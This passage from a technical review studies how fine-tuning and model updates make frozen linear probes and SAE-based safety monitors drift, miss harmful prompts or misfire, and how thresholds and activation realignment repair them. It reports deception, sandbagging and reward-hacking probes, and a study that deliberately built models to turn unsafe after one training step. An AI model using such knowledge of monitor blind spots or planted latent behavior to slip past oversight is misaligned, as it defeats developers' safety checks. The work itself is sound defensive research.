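Keeping the dictionary fixed avoids this problem because each feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) applied public SAEs for Gemma 3 1B unchanged while fine-tuning the model on one task at a time. At intervals, Chopra compared the model's activations and SAE feature values with those of the original model on the same texts. These are the average cosine similarities at layer 22 during training on a logical-reasoning dataset.

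| Training examples | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The activations seem to nearly stop changing after the first 400 examples, while the features continue to diverge. Chopra concludes that the activations change substantially despite their high cosine. This is plausible, since a few large entries can dominate a cosine. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a probe that reads the second entry would give them opposite scores.

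The cosine between features probably overstates the change, because these SAEs set any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small movement can switch a feature off entirely. The activations also moved appreciably, since a cosine of 0.960 means a displacement of 28% of an activation's length. Moving activations equally far in random directions would show how much of the feature divergence is specific to fine-tuning.

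Du, Tang and colleagues found smaller and more concentrated changes from reinforcement learning in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They trained a single SAE on pooled activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its checkpoints during training on mathematics. Because the data includes later checkpoints, the SAE can learn features that the original model lacked. They define a feature's drift as the change in its average value between the first checkpoint and the last.

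In Du and colleagues' study, only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that strengthened mostly marked formatting, such as breaks between steps and the edges of formulas, while some features for a problem's quantities and objects weakened. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so the number of steps would have been a poor measure of the change. A probe for formatting would probably have been at greater risk than one for an unrelated concept, but the study did not test probes. Its measure can fail to detect changes that cancel out, such as when a feature strengthens on half the prompts and weakens on the other half.

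A feature can also keep its direction but start to respond to different texts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on base models and found that they still reconstructed the chat versions' activations well. But on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They also found features that responded to harmful requests in a chat model but were largely inactive on the same requests in its base model. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen could read such a feature's direction perfectly and still begin to flag new kinds of text.

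### When accuracy stops moving

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of training OLMo-2 1B. A new probe at each of the 16 layers was trained to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and was only 95% at step 36,000.

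To detect changes that accuracy misses, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the activations and increases it until the probe fails. The critical noise is

σ* = smallest tested σ at which accuracy on *h* + noise falls below 60%

where σ is the spread of the noise in each entry. A low σ* means that the probe is fragile. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average σ* fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which looks like a large loss of robustness behind a flat accuracy curve.

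Most of this fall was due to the scale of the activations. If every activation shrinks to a quarter of its length, it is four times closer to the probe's boundary, and a quarter of the noise is enough to push it across, even though the classes are still as well separated relative to their spread. When Reblitz-Richardson divided each layer's activations by their typical size and repeated the test, σ* stayed nearly flat, from 13.8 to 15.0, so the probes had not become much more fragile relative to the size of the activations. The probes were all refitted, so the test doesn't show whether the change of scale would have harmed a frozen probe.

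Another of Reblitz-Richardson's tests gives better evidence that the network was learning something the first probe's accuracy didn't show. It used sentences about acts whose moral status depends on context, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. New probes trained on three kinds of sentence and tested on a fourth were 55% accurate at the start, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000 onward. Some of this improvement came after the first probe's accuracy had levelled off. A classifier that only counted words was 86% accurate on the first probe's sentences, so that probe could have read loaded words, moral judgements in context or a changing mixture of the two.

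Fine-tuning a model on different texts can also produce probes that are about equally accurate but differ in fragility. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one copy on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on a text by Darwin. The probes' best accuracy was 74% or 75% in all three. After correction for scale, the copy trained on repeated statements had a σ* of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the 95% interval for the gap between the statement-trained and fable-trained copies runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

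### When the model changes how it uses the information

A feature's importance to the model's behavior can also change during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders, SAEs that learn shared features for several checkpoints but give each feature a separate decoder direction at each one. They estimated a feature's contribution to the model's performance at each checkpoint as a share of its total across the checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the share for a feature representing the singular noun "woman" fell from 0.55 after 1 billion tokens of training to 0.10 after 4 billion, then rose to 0.34 after 286 billion.

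Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes could read with what models answered, before and after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one task, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts. Laubrock measured both probes and answers by *d*′, calculated from AUC, where 0 is chance and a negative value means the order is reversed. Post-training lowered the *d*′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, although probes in the same models separated the texts well.

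Laubrock then moved probes between the base and post-trained versions. Averaged over models, probes on the words of the text lost at most 0.15 in *d*′ at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. The direction that separated the two kinds of text was therefore about the same while the model read the text, but had changed by the time it answered. The small loss on the words of the text is informative mainly for short chat messages, because the probes for longer texts were often at the highest measurable *d*′ in both versions. Laubrock also rescaled each version's activations by their own statistics, so the probes were not truly frozen.

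Probe transfer compares directions, but it can't show whether a change in direction caused the change in the answers. To test that, Laubrock patched activations from one version into the other. In Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the *d*′ for textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, patching the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model gave a *d*′ of −0.11, while patching those for the question after the text raised it to 0.41. By the middle of the network, then, the difference was in the activations for the question. In layers 2 to 12, part of it was also in the activations for the text, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model processed the text.

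The second task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training improved some models' answers on this task. The highest possible *d*′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
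| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Newly trained probes could detect truth in every model, including the two base models that answered badly. In OLMo 2, moving probes between the base and final versions did not reduce their performance in the upper layers. Someone who looked only at the probes would have concluded that post-training had changed almost nothing.

Patching located the improvement at different token positions in the two models. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's activations for the statement itself at layer 12 with those of the fine-tuned model transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23% at any layer, and the activations after the statement carried most of the improvement. This suggests that in OLMo 2, training mostly changed how the model represented a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already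 use the changed representation. But a patch transfers all the information accumulated at those positions up to that layer, so it shows where the difference is at that layer, not which computation produced it.

Laubrock also added 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, which raised the *d*′ of its answers on new news texts to 4.28, compared with −0.30 without them. Probes on the words of the text could still be transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last token, the transfer loss for newspaper texts was 2.09 with correct labels and 0.86 with random labels, even though random labels barely changed the answers. A probe's transfer loss is therefore an unreliable guide to how much training has changed the model's behavior.

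### Is such a probe still attached?

Whether a probe is tied to the intended feature depends on what it was meant to measure. The probes on OLMo 2 accurately detected whether a negated statement was true, both before and after post-training. If that was their purpose, the model's failure to use the information does not count against them. If they were meant to predict the model's answers, the same scores did so poorly for the base model and much better for the final version. In that case, the probes became tied to the intended feature because the model changed, while their accuracy at detecting truth stayed the same.

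Even when a probe is highly accurate, there is some doubt about its first interpretation. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in, then tested them on negated statements. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes' AUCs for truth were about 0.18 and 0.16, so they mostly tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained on the same simple statements reached about 0.69 and 0.98. The same training sentences and labels had produced probes that tracked something different.

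The authorship probes are even more doubtful. Classifiers that counted words did at least as well, and probes trained on newspaper articles tended to swap the human and AI labels on chat messages. The probes may have detected features typical of AI-written news rather than a general feature for authorship.

The distinction matters for lie detectors that flag a model's answer when it conflicts with a truth probe. The Apertus base model answered "False" to almost every negated statement, so such a detector would have flagged its answers to nearly all the true ones as lies. After fine-tuning, the flags would have disappeared, more likely because the model had learned to handle negation than because it had become more honest.

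## How does a small shift in a probe's scores affect a monitor in use?

If an update moves every score slightly in the same direction, a monitor with a fixed threshold can miss many more harmful prompts or flag several times as many harmless ones, while the AUC stays the same.

### How developers use probes as monitors

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported early results for a probe that read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as it responded in scenarios such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probe distinguished deceptive from honest responses with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered it insufficient as a robust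 defense, and noted that it sometimes responded when deception was only the topic.

The 1% applies only to unrelated chat. Honest responses in the same scenarios as the deceptive ones may score higher. If scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUC of 0.96 that catches 95% of the deceptive responses in a scenario also flags about 20% of the honest ones there.

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and applied them only to the user's input. They set the threshold using a weighted mix of errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

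The table compares the selected probe, a simpler linear probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the prompts. The selected probe passes each token's activation through a small MLP, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt.

| Prompts | Error | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
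|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

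Linear probes may perform better than their results here suggest, because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training procedure for larger probes. Every shift they tested was a change in the prompts, so the error rates don't measure how a frozen probe would perform after an update to Gemini.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Developers can also combine the two, using the probe for clear cases and the language model only for prompts with intermediate probe scores. This combination sent less than 10% of prompts to the language model and had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large.

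In late 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a further reason for reading activations: Anthropic's models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. These tools are not probes, but an update to the model could affect them too because they depend on the same activations.

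Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, proposes probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward through a shortcut such as copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. Goodfire wants to use its probes during training, where they could pause a run when reward hacking begins. Locality matters even more during training because the weights change at every step.

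### The same AUC with different errors

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for harmless prompts and mean 3 for harmful ones, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 75% of harmful prompts. This threshold is realistic, since Kramár and colleagues' weights for ordinary traffic and attacks would give one of about 2.27.

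The table shows what happens when an update raises every score by 0.5, lowers it by 0.5, or shrinks it by a fifth.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| Shrinks by a fifth | 0.2% | 54% | 0.983 |

None of these changes alters the order of the scores, so the AUC stays at 0.983. But a developer who set the threshold to keep false alarms low gets more than three times as many false alarms in one case, and in another misses 43% of harmful prompts instead of 25%.

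A stricter threshold makes the relative changes larger. At a threshold of 3.09, the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the monitor catches 46% of harmful prompts. Raising every score by 0.5 multiplies the false positives by almost five, and lowering every score by 0.5 reduces the share of harmful prompts caught to 28%.

Real updates rarely move both classes equally. If only the harmful scores fall by 0.5, detection again drops to 57%, while the AUC falls by 0.022, from 0.983 to 0.961. This AUC loss is less than half of what Duan counts as a big drop. The harmfulness monitor in Duan's benchmark showed a similar gap, with a median loss of 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points in detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

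### Long prompts and second opinions

A monitor that uses the highest score in a long prompt can be especially sensitive to an upward shift. Suppose a harmless prompt has a million tokens, whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For the monitor to flag only 1% of such prompts, each token must have about a one in 100 million chance of exceeding the threshold. If every score rises by 0.5, that chance increases about sixteenfold, and the monitor flags about 15% of the prompts. Scores of neighboring tokens are not independent in practice, so the real increase would probably differ.

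A shift has different consequences when a second classifier checks the prompts that the probe flags. In the earlier example, harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3. If the probe sends every prompt scoring above 1.405 to a language model for a final decision, the language model receives 8% of harmless prompts, and 5.5% of harmful ones never reach it. If every score rises by 0.5, it receives 18% of harmless prompts. It can still clear them, so the main effect is that running it costs more than twice as much. If every score falls by 0.5, 13.7% of harmful prompts never reach the language model, and it can't correct those errors however accurate it is.

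### Why a failure can go unnoticed

A stale probe produces no error message, so developers have to spot the failure in its results. They can check the prompts the monitor flags, but they usually have no labels for the ones it lets through.

Suppose the monitor without a second classifier checks a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At first it flags about 10,740 prompts, of which 750, or 7%, are harmful. After every score falls by 0.5, it flags about 2,920, of which 569, or 19%, are harmful. Reviewers would see fewer false alarms and a higher share of harmful prompts, which could look like an improvement, although the monitor misses 181 more harmful prompts each day.

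The developer might notice that the number of flags has dropped by almost three quarters. But if only the scores of harmful prompts fall, the monitor still flags about 10,560 prompts a day, less than 2% fewer than before, and ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide the difference. An upward shift is easier to spot, because the monitor flags about 34,770 prompts a day and many users who sent harmless prompts may complain.

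### Why tests before an update are not enough

Testing the model's own behavior before an update doesn't solve the problem either. Such tests are incomplete even for a fixed model. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI calls them proxies because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI also found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production.

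Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger limit in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. Two networks can give the same output for every input, yet behave differently after the same single training step on harmless data. Even unlimited tests of the original outputs therefore can't guarantee good behavior after the step. The proof uses the kind of invertible map *A* that changes a network's activations but not its outputs, because such a map also changes how the weights respond to training.

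For example, suppose a network has two weights, with hidden value *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* and output *w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*, so only the product of the weights affects its output. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Suppose a training step at *x* = 1 subtracts 0.01 × *w*<sub>2</sub> from *w*<sub>1</sub>, and 0.01 × *w*<sub>1</sub> from *w*<sub>2</sub>. The table shows three such networks that all start with an output of 1.

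| Weights before | Weights after | Hidden value, before and after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 1 → 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 9.999 and 0 | 10 → 9.999 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 0 and 9.999 | 0.1 → 0 | 0 |

No test of the outputs could distinguish the three networks before the step, but afterward the first has barely changed and the other two output 0 for every input. These two behave identically before and after the step, yet a probe on the hidden value would work almost as before in one and receive only zeros in the other. Developers therefore can't establish a probe's locality with behavioral tests, even if they repeat the tests after the update.

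Bakman and colleagues also produced the effect in language models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at their current weights and badly after one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. Before the step, the altered Llama responded safely to 95% of harmful requests from a standard collection, compared with 97.5% for the original model. After the step, the altered model responded safely to only 8.5%, compared with 97% for the original.

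The effect depended on the training data and the size of the training steps. When the step used mathematics problems instead, the altered Llama still responded safely to 92% of the requests. The effect also disappeared when the training steps were a tenth as large. Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases, so their results do not show that most updates are dangerous. The results are still a reason to test again after an update. The researchers did not test whether a probe could detect the hidden behavior in advance.

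### Small changes and distant cases

A monitor can also fail because new prompts are very unlike its training examples, which is a failure to generalize to distant cases rather than a failure of locality. With the same model weights, the linear probe for Gemini missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal from the attack.

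Deception probes can fail in a similar way. A 2026 test used five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of Apollo's datasets, covering dishonest role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, probes had a mean AUC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. In the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

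Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUCs of 0.157 to 0.273 across five tests, so they usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing their scores would help on that dataset, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that. The average AUC on the other 25 tests is still only about 0.52.

The test did not include the 70-billion-parameter model that Apollo studied, so its author notes that it does not refute Apollo's results. The smaller models processed responses that the large model had written, so their activations may not reflect any deception of their own. The probes may also have learned features of the response format, since the role-play responses were free dialogue and the sandbagging responses were multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had an AUC of at least 0.99 even in the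 smallest model, which also suggests that they relied on a shortcut.

Going from dialogue to multiple choice changes almost everything about a text, so these results don't show how the probes would respond to a typo or a light round of fine-tuning. A probe that detects a style of dialogue could classify every text the same way after quantization and still be useless on exam answers. A probe that ranks responses well on many datasets could detect far fewer cases after a small update moves its scores relative to the threshold. Developers therefore need to test both how well a probe works across datasets and how stable it is under small changes. Even a probe that passes both tests may fail when training rewards a model for lowering the probe's score.

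## How can a probe be kept or made accurate again after the model changes?

A developer can often restore a frozen probe's AUC without new labels by mapping the updated model's activations back into the old coordinates. But a restored AUC doesn't guarantee that the probe reads the intended feature or that its old threshold still works, so each needs a separate test.

### Predicting which probes to check

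A developer with many probes can start with those most likely to have failed. Duan trained a predictor to estimate each probe's loss of AUC before anyone tests it on the updated model. It uses four groups of features:

- **Description:** the model, the monitor, the layer and the planned update.
- **Performance on the old model:** AUC, calibration error, and detection at fixed false-positive rates.
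- **Signs of fragility:** for example, how little the AUC exceeds the minimum for inclusion, or whether the update trains the behavior that the monitor detects.
- **Geometry:** for example, the distance between the class means, the spread within classes and the length of the weight vector.

The predictor learns from measured losses, so using it requires running a benchmark first. Duan compared it with eight lookup tables, each of which predicts the average loss of similar cases, such as all probes with the same update and layer. Each test withheld part of the benchmark from training and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

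| Withheld from training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.616 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had required a margin of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three. In a comparison of feature groups, the description alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding the other three groups raised this only to 0.703.

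The largest margin probably overstates how well the predictor handles new kinds of update. Duan counts LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although they damaged almost exactly the same probes. When the test withheld one, the training data still contained the other, and a learned predictor could use that similarity more easily than a lookup table could. The test that withheld a whole model is a better guide for a developer with a new model, and it had the smallest margin.

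The ranking can still save work. Duan checked only the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk and found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than by choosing cases with a lookup table or at random. But the predictor estimates losses of AUC, so it misses updates that move scores across the threshold without changing their order.

### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. The false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved in 11 of 18 tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

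A developer can detect such a shift without labelling anything new, by scoring the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold on the updated model. Counting how many exceed the threshold is the simplest check, but with 1,000 prompts and a 1% rate only about ten do, so the count is noisy. The mean and standard deviation of the scores use all the prompts. In the earlier example, harmless scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold was 2.326. If an update changes the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the false-positive rate becomes

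1 − Φ((2.326 − 0.3)/1.2) = 1 − Φ(1.69) ≈ 4.6%

In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, a check based on these two numbers caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%.

The repair is to choose a new threshold that 1% of the stored prompts exceed. This returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine tests of the first phase. It works only if the stored prompts resemble the harmless prompts that users currently send. A new threshold can't recover detection lost because harmful and harmless scores have moved closer together. If only the harmful scores fall, a check on harmless prompts won't reveal the change.

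### Realigning the activations

When the AUC itself has fallen, the developer can try realignment. The inputs are a set of unlabelled prompts and the activations of both models on each one. Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be the old model's activation for prompt *i* and *h*′<sub>i</sub> the new model's. A standard way to fit the map is to choose the matrix *A* and vector *c* that minimize

Σ ‖*Ah*′<sub>i</sub> + *c* − *h*<sub>i</sub>‖² + λ‖*A*‖²

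With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. For activations with 4,096 entries, *A* contains 16.8 million numbers, and with fewer prompts than entries, ordinary least squares can usually reproduce every pair exactly, including the noise. Ridge regression uses a positive λ to limit this by keeping the numbers in *A* small. An orthogonal Procrustes fit instead allows only rotations and reflections. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) subtracts each network's average activation before such a fit and adjusts the classifier's offset afterwards. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) notes that ridge regression can also undo stretching that differs between directions, which a rotation can't.

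The frozen probe then scores the mapped activation:

score = *w*·(*Ah*′ + *c*) + *b* = (*A*<sup>T</sup>*w*)·*h*′ + (*w*·*c* + *b*)

Duan writes the repaired score as *h*(*A*φ′(*x*)), where *h* is the probe, *A* is the map, and φ′(*x*) is the new activation. As the right-hand side above shows, the developer can build the map into the probe's weights once, so the repair adds no computation when the monitor runs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same transpose rule to move probes between different models.

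For example, the probe with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1 gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 4. Suppose an update rotates every activation by 90°, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The frozen probe gives this new activation a score of −2 − 3 − 1 = −6. Rotating the activations back before applying the probe is equivalent to changing its weights to (1, 2), which restores the score to −1 + 6 − 1 = 4.

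Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts that were not in the probes' test data. Of 216 cases, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The repaired cases included 51 of the 54 for the personal-data monitor, whose frozen probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC. The monitor's realigned AUC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. For harmfulness, the realigned AUC was 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update.

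Two controls tested whether an arbitrary map would have worked. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other shuffled the pairs before fitting, so each new activation was paired with the old activation for a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing the two models' activations for the same prompt.

The count of 111 successful repairs out of 111 is less impressive than the AUCs, because Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.68 would have passed at 0.71. Duan also reports that no probe needed score calibration, but this criterion could not have detected such a need, because adjusting scores without changing their order doesn't affect AUC.

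Shire and Kim tested the old threshold after realignment. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a ridge map and in 13 of 27 with a Procrustes map. A likely reason is that ridge regression pulls its predictions toward the average, which changes the spread of the scores. The threshold therefore needs resetting after realignment too.

Realignment may also work less well after heavier training. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study that followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, but it sometimes closed less of the gap or did worse than the frozen probe.

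Recovering the full AUC doesn't show that the probe is attached. If the old probe read alarming words, a perfect map from the new activations to the old ones makes it read them again. The map can also detach a probe that was attached. Suppose the old activation is (*z*, *c*), where *z* is intent and *c* is vocabulary, both +1 or −1, and the probe reads only *z*. An update erases intent, leaving (0, *c*). If *z* and *c* agree in 95% of the prompts used to fit the map, the least-squares estimate of *z* is 0.9*c*, so the map fills in intent from vocabulary. The realigned probe is 95% accurate on those prompts, but its response to intent is 0 and its leakage is 1.

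If a probe transfers accurately, that is also weak evidence that the recovered direction affects the model's behavior in the same way. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes on features carried between models by a linear map usually worked without retraining. But steering the target model's output language with the same approach worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

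### Describing activations by their distance from examples

Realignment needs a new map after every update. Bakker and Louizos try to avoid this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* by training the probe on coordinates that models are more likely to share. They choose a few hundred anchors, which are ordinary example prompts, and describe each activation by its angle to the activation of every anchor:

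angle to anchor *a* = arccos( *h*(*x*)·*h*(*a*) / (‖*h*(*x*)‖ ‖*h*(*a*)‖) )

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. Rotating all activations together leaves the angles unchanged. For example, (1, 1) is 45° from both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and remains so if all three rotate by 90°. But stretching changes the angles. If the first entry of every activation doubles, the angles in this example become 27° and 63°. The method therefore handles only some of the affine maps that can leave a model's outputs unchanged.

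In the main, "global" version, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers into one vector, so they didn't have to match layers between models. To move a probe to a new model, they ran the anchors through that model and applied the probe unchanged. They chose among probes from several source models by testing each on the other source models, so they needed no labels from the target. These are some of the resulting AUCs.

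| Task | Target's own anchored probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU exam questions | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The same, with GPT-OSS-20B as the target | 0.787 | 0.524 |

The GPT-OSS result was close to chance even though a probe trained on that model worked, so the information was present but the models encoded it in incompatible ways. On TruthfulQA, most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, where every probe transferred from another model performed near chance. The direction of transfer also mattered. A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion weights reached 0.948 on one with 70 billion, while transfer in the other direction was near chance. Losses were larger at a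 fixed false-positive rate. On the mathematics task, detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49% to 39%.

Bakker and Louizos also tested anchored probes after the light refusal training that had lowered the AUC of ordinary probes on XSTest. In this test, the global anchored probe joined six layers, while the ordinary and "local" anchored probes read one layer at a time.

| Model and update | Ordinary | Global anchored | Local anchored |
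|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.075 |

The global probes lost the least AUC, but anchors may not be the main reason. Local anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model, so joining the layers seems to matter more. The global probes also started with AUCs above 0.99, where a given loss of class separation lowers AUC only slightly. By the earlier formula, global and local anchored probes on the 3B model both kept a little over 70% of their separation in the first row. The global probes had a real advantage on the 7B model, where they kept about 94% and the local ones about half.

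Insensitivity to rotation doesn't explain these results either, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the old model. If an update rotates only the new activations, their angles to the old anchors change. Running the anchors through the updated model should correct this, but it did not reliably help. On the 3B model with 512 examples, it increased the global probes' losses from about 0.035 to about 0.06.

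### Holding features in place during training

A developer who controls the training can instead penalize movement of the features that a probe reads. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, did this for the direction *r* from the average activation for harmless instructions to the average for malicious ones. They recorded *r*·*h* for the training answers before fine-tuning, then minimized

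ordinary training error + α × sum of |*r*·*h* now − *r*·*h* before|

where the sum runs over layers and tokens. Since *r*·*h* is the score of a difference-of-means probe without its offset, the penalty discourages changes in that probe's scores on the training texts.

Three chat models were fine-tuned on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, with accuracy on the reasoning task in parentheses.

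| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% (42%) | 6% (74%) | 19% (63%) |
| No penalty | 61% (66%) | 71% (77%) | 69% (75%) |
| Mild penalty throughout | 29% (66%) | 63% (76%) | 36% (75%) |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20% (66%) | 38% (77%) | 34% (76%) |
| The same, with 1,000 safety examples | 13% (67%) | 9% (76%) | 18% (75%) |

None of these versions noticeably reduced accuracy on the task, but a strong penalty throughout training did. Applying the strong penalty only at the start avoided that loss of accuracy but required longer training. Du, Fan and colleagues chose the start because the refusal direction moved most then.

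The penalty kept the direction closer to its original position, but the experiment did not test a frozen monitor. Such a monitor might benefit less than the refusal rates suggest, because when almost all the training texts are harmless, the penalty stabilizes the scores of harmless texts while the scores of harmful ones can still fall. This may partly explain why adding safety examples helped so much.

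*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to protect many features at once. A feature's drift is the average absolute change in its value. Training penalizes a protected feature's drift only above a set limit, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. A second penalty applies if features that the new task needs move too little, because the model could otherwise avoid the first penalty by learning nothing.

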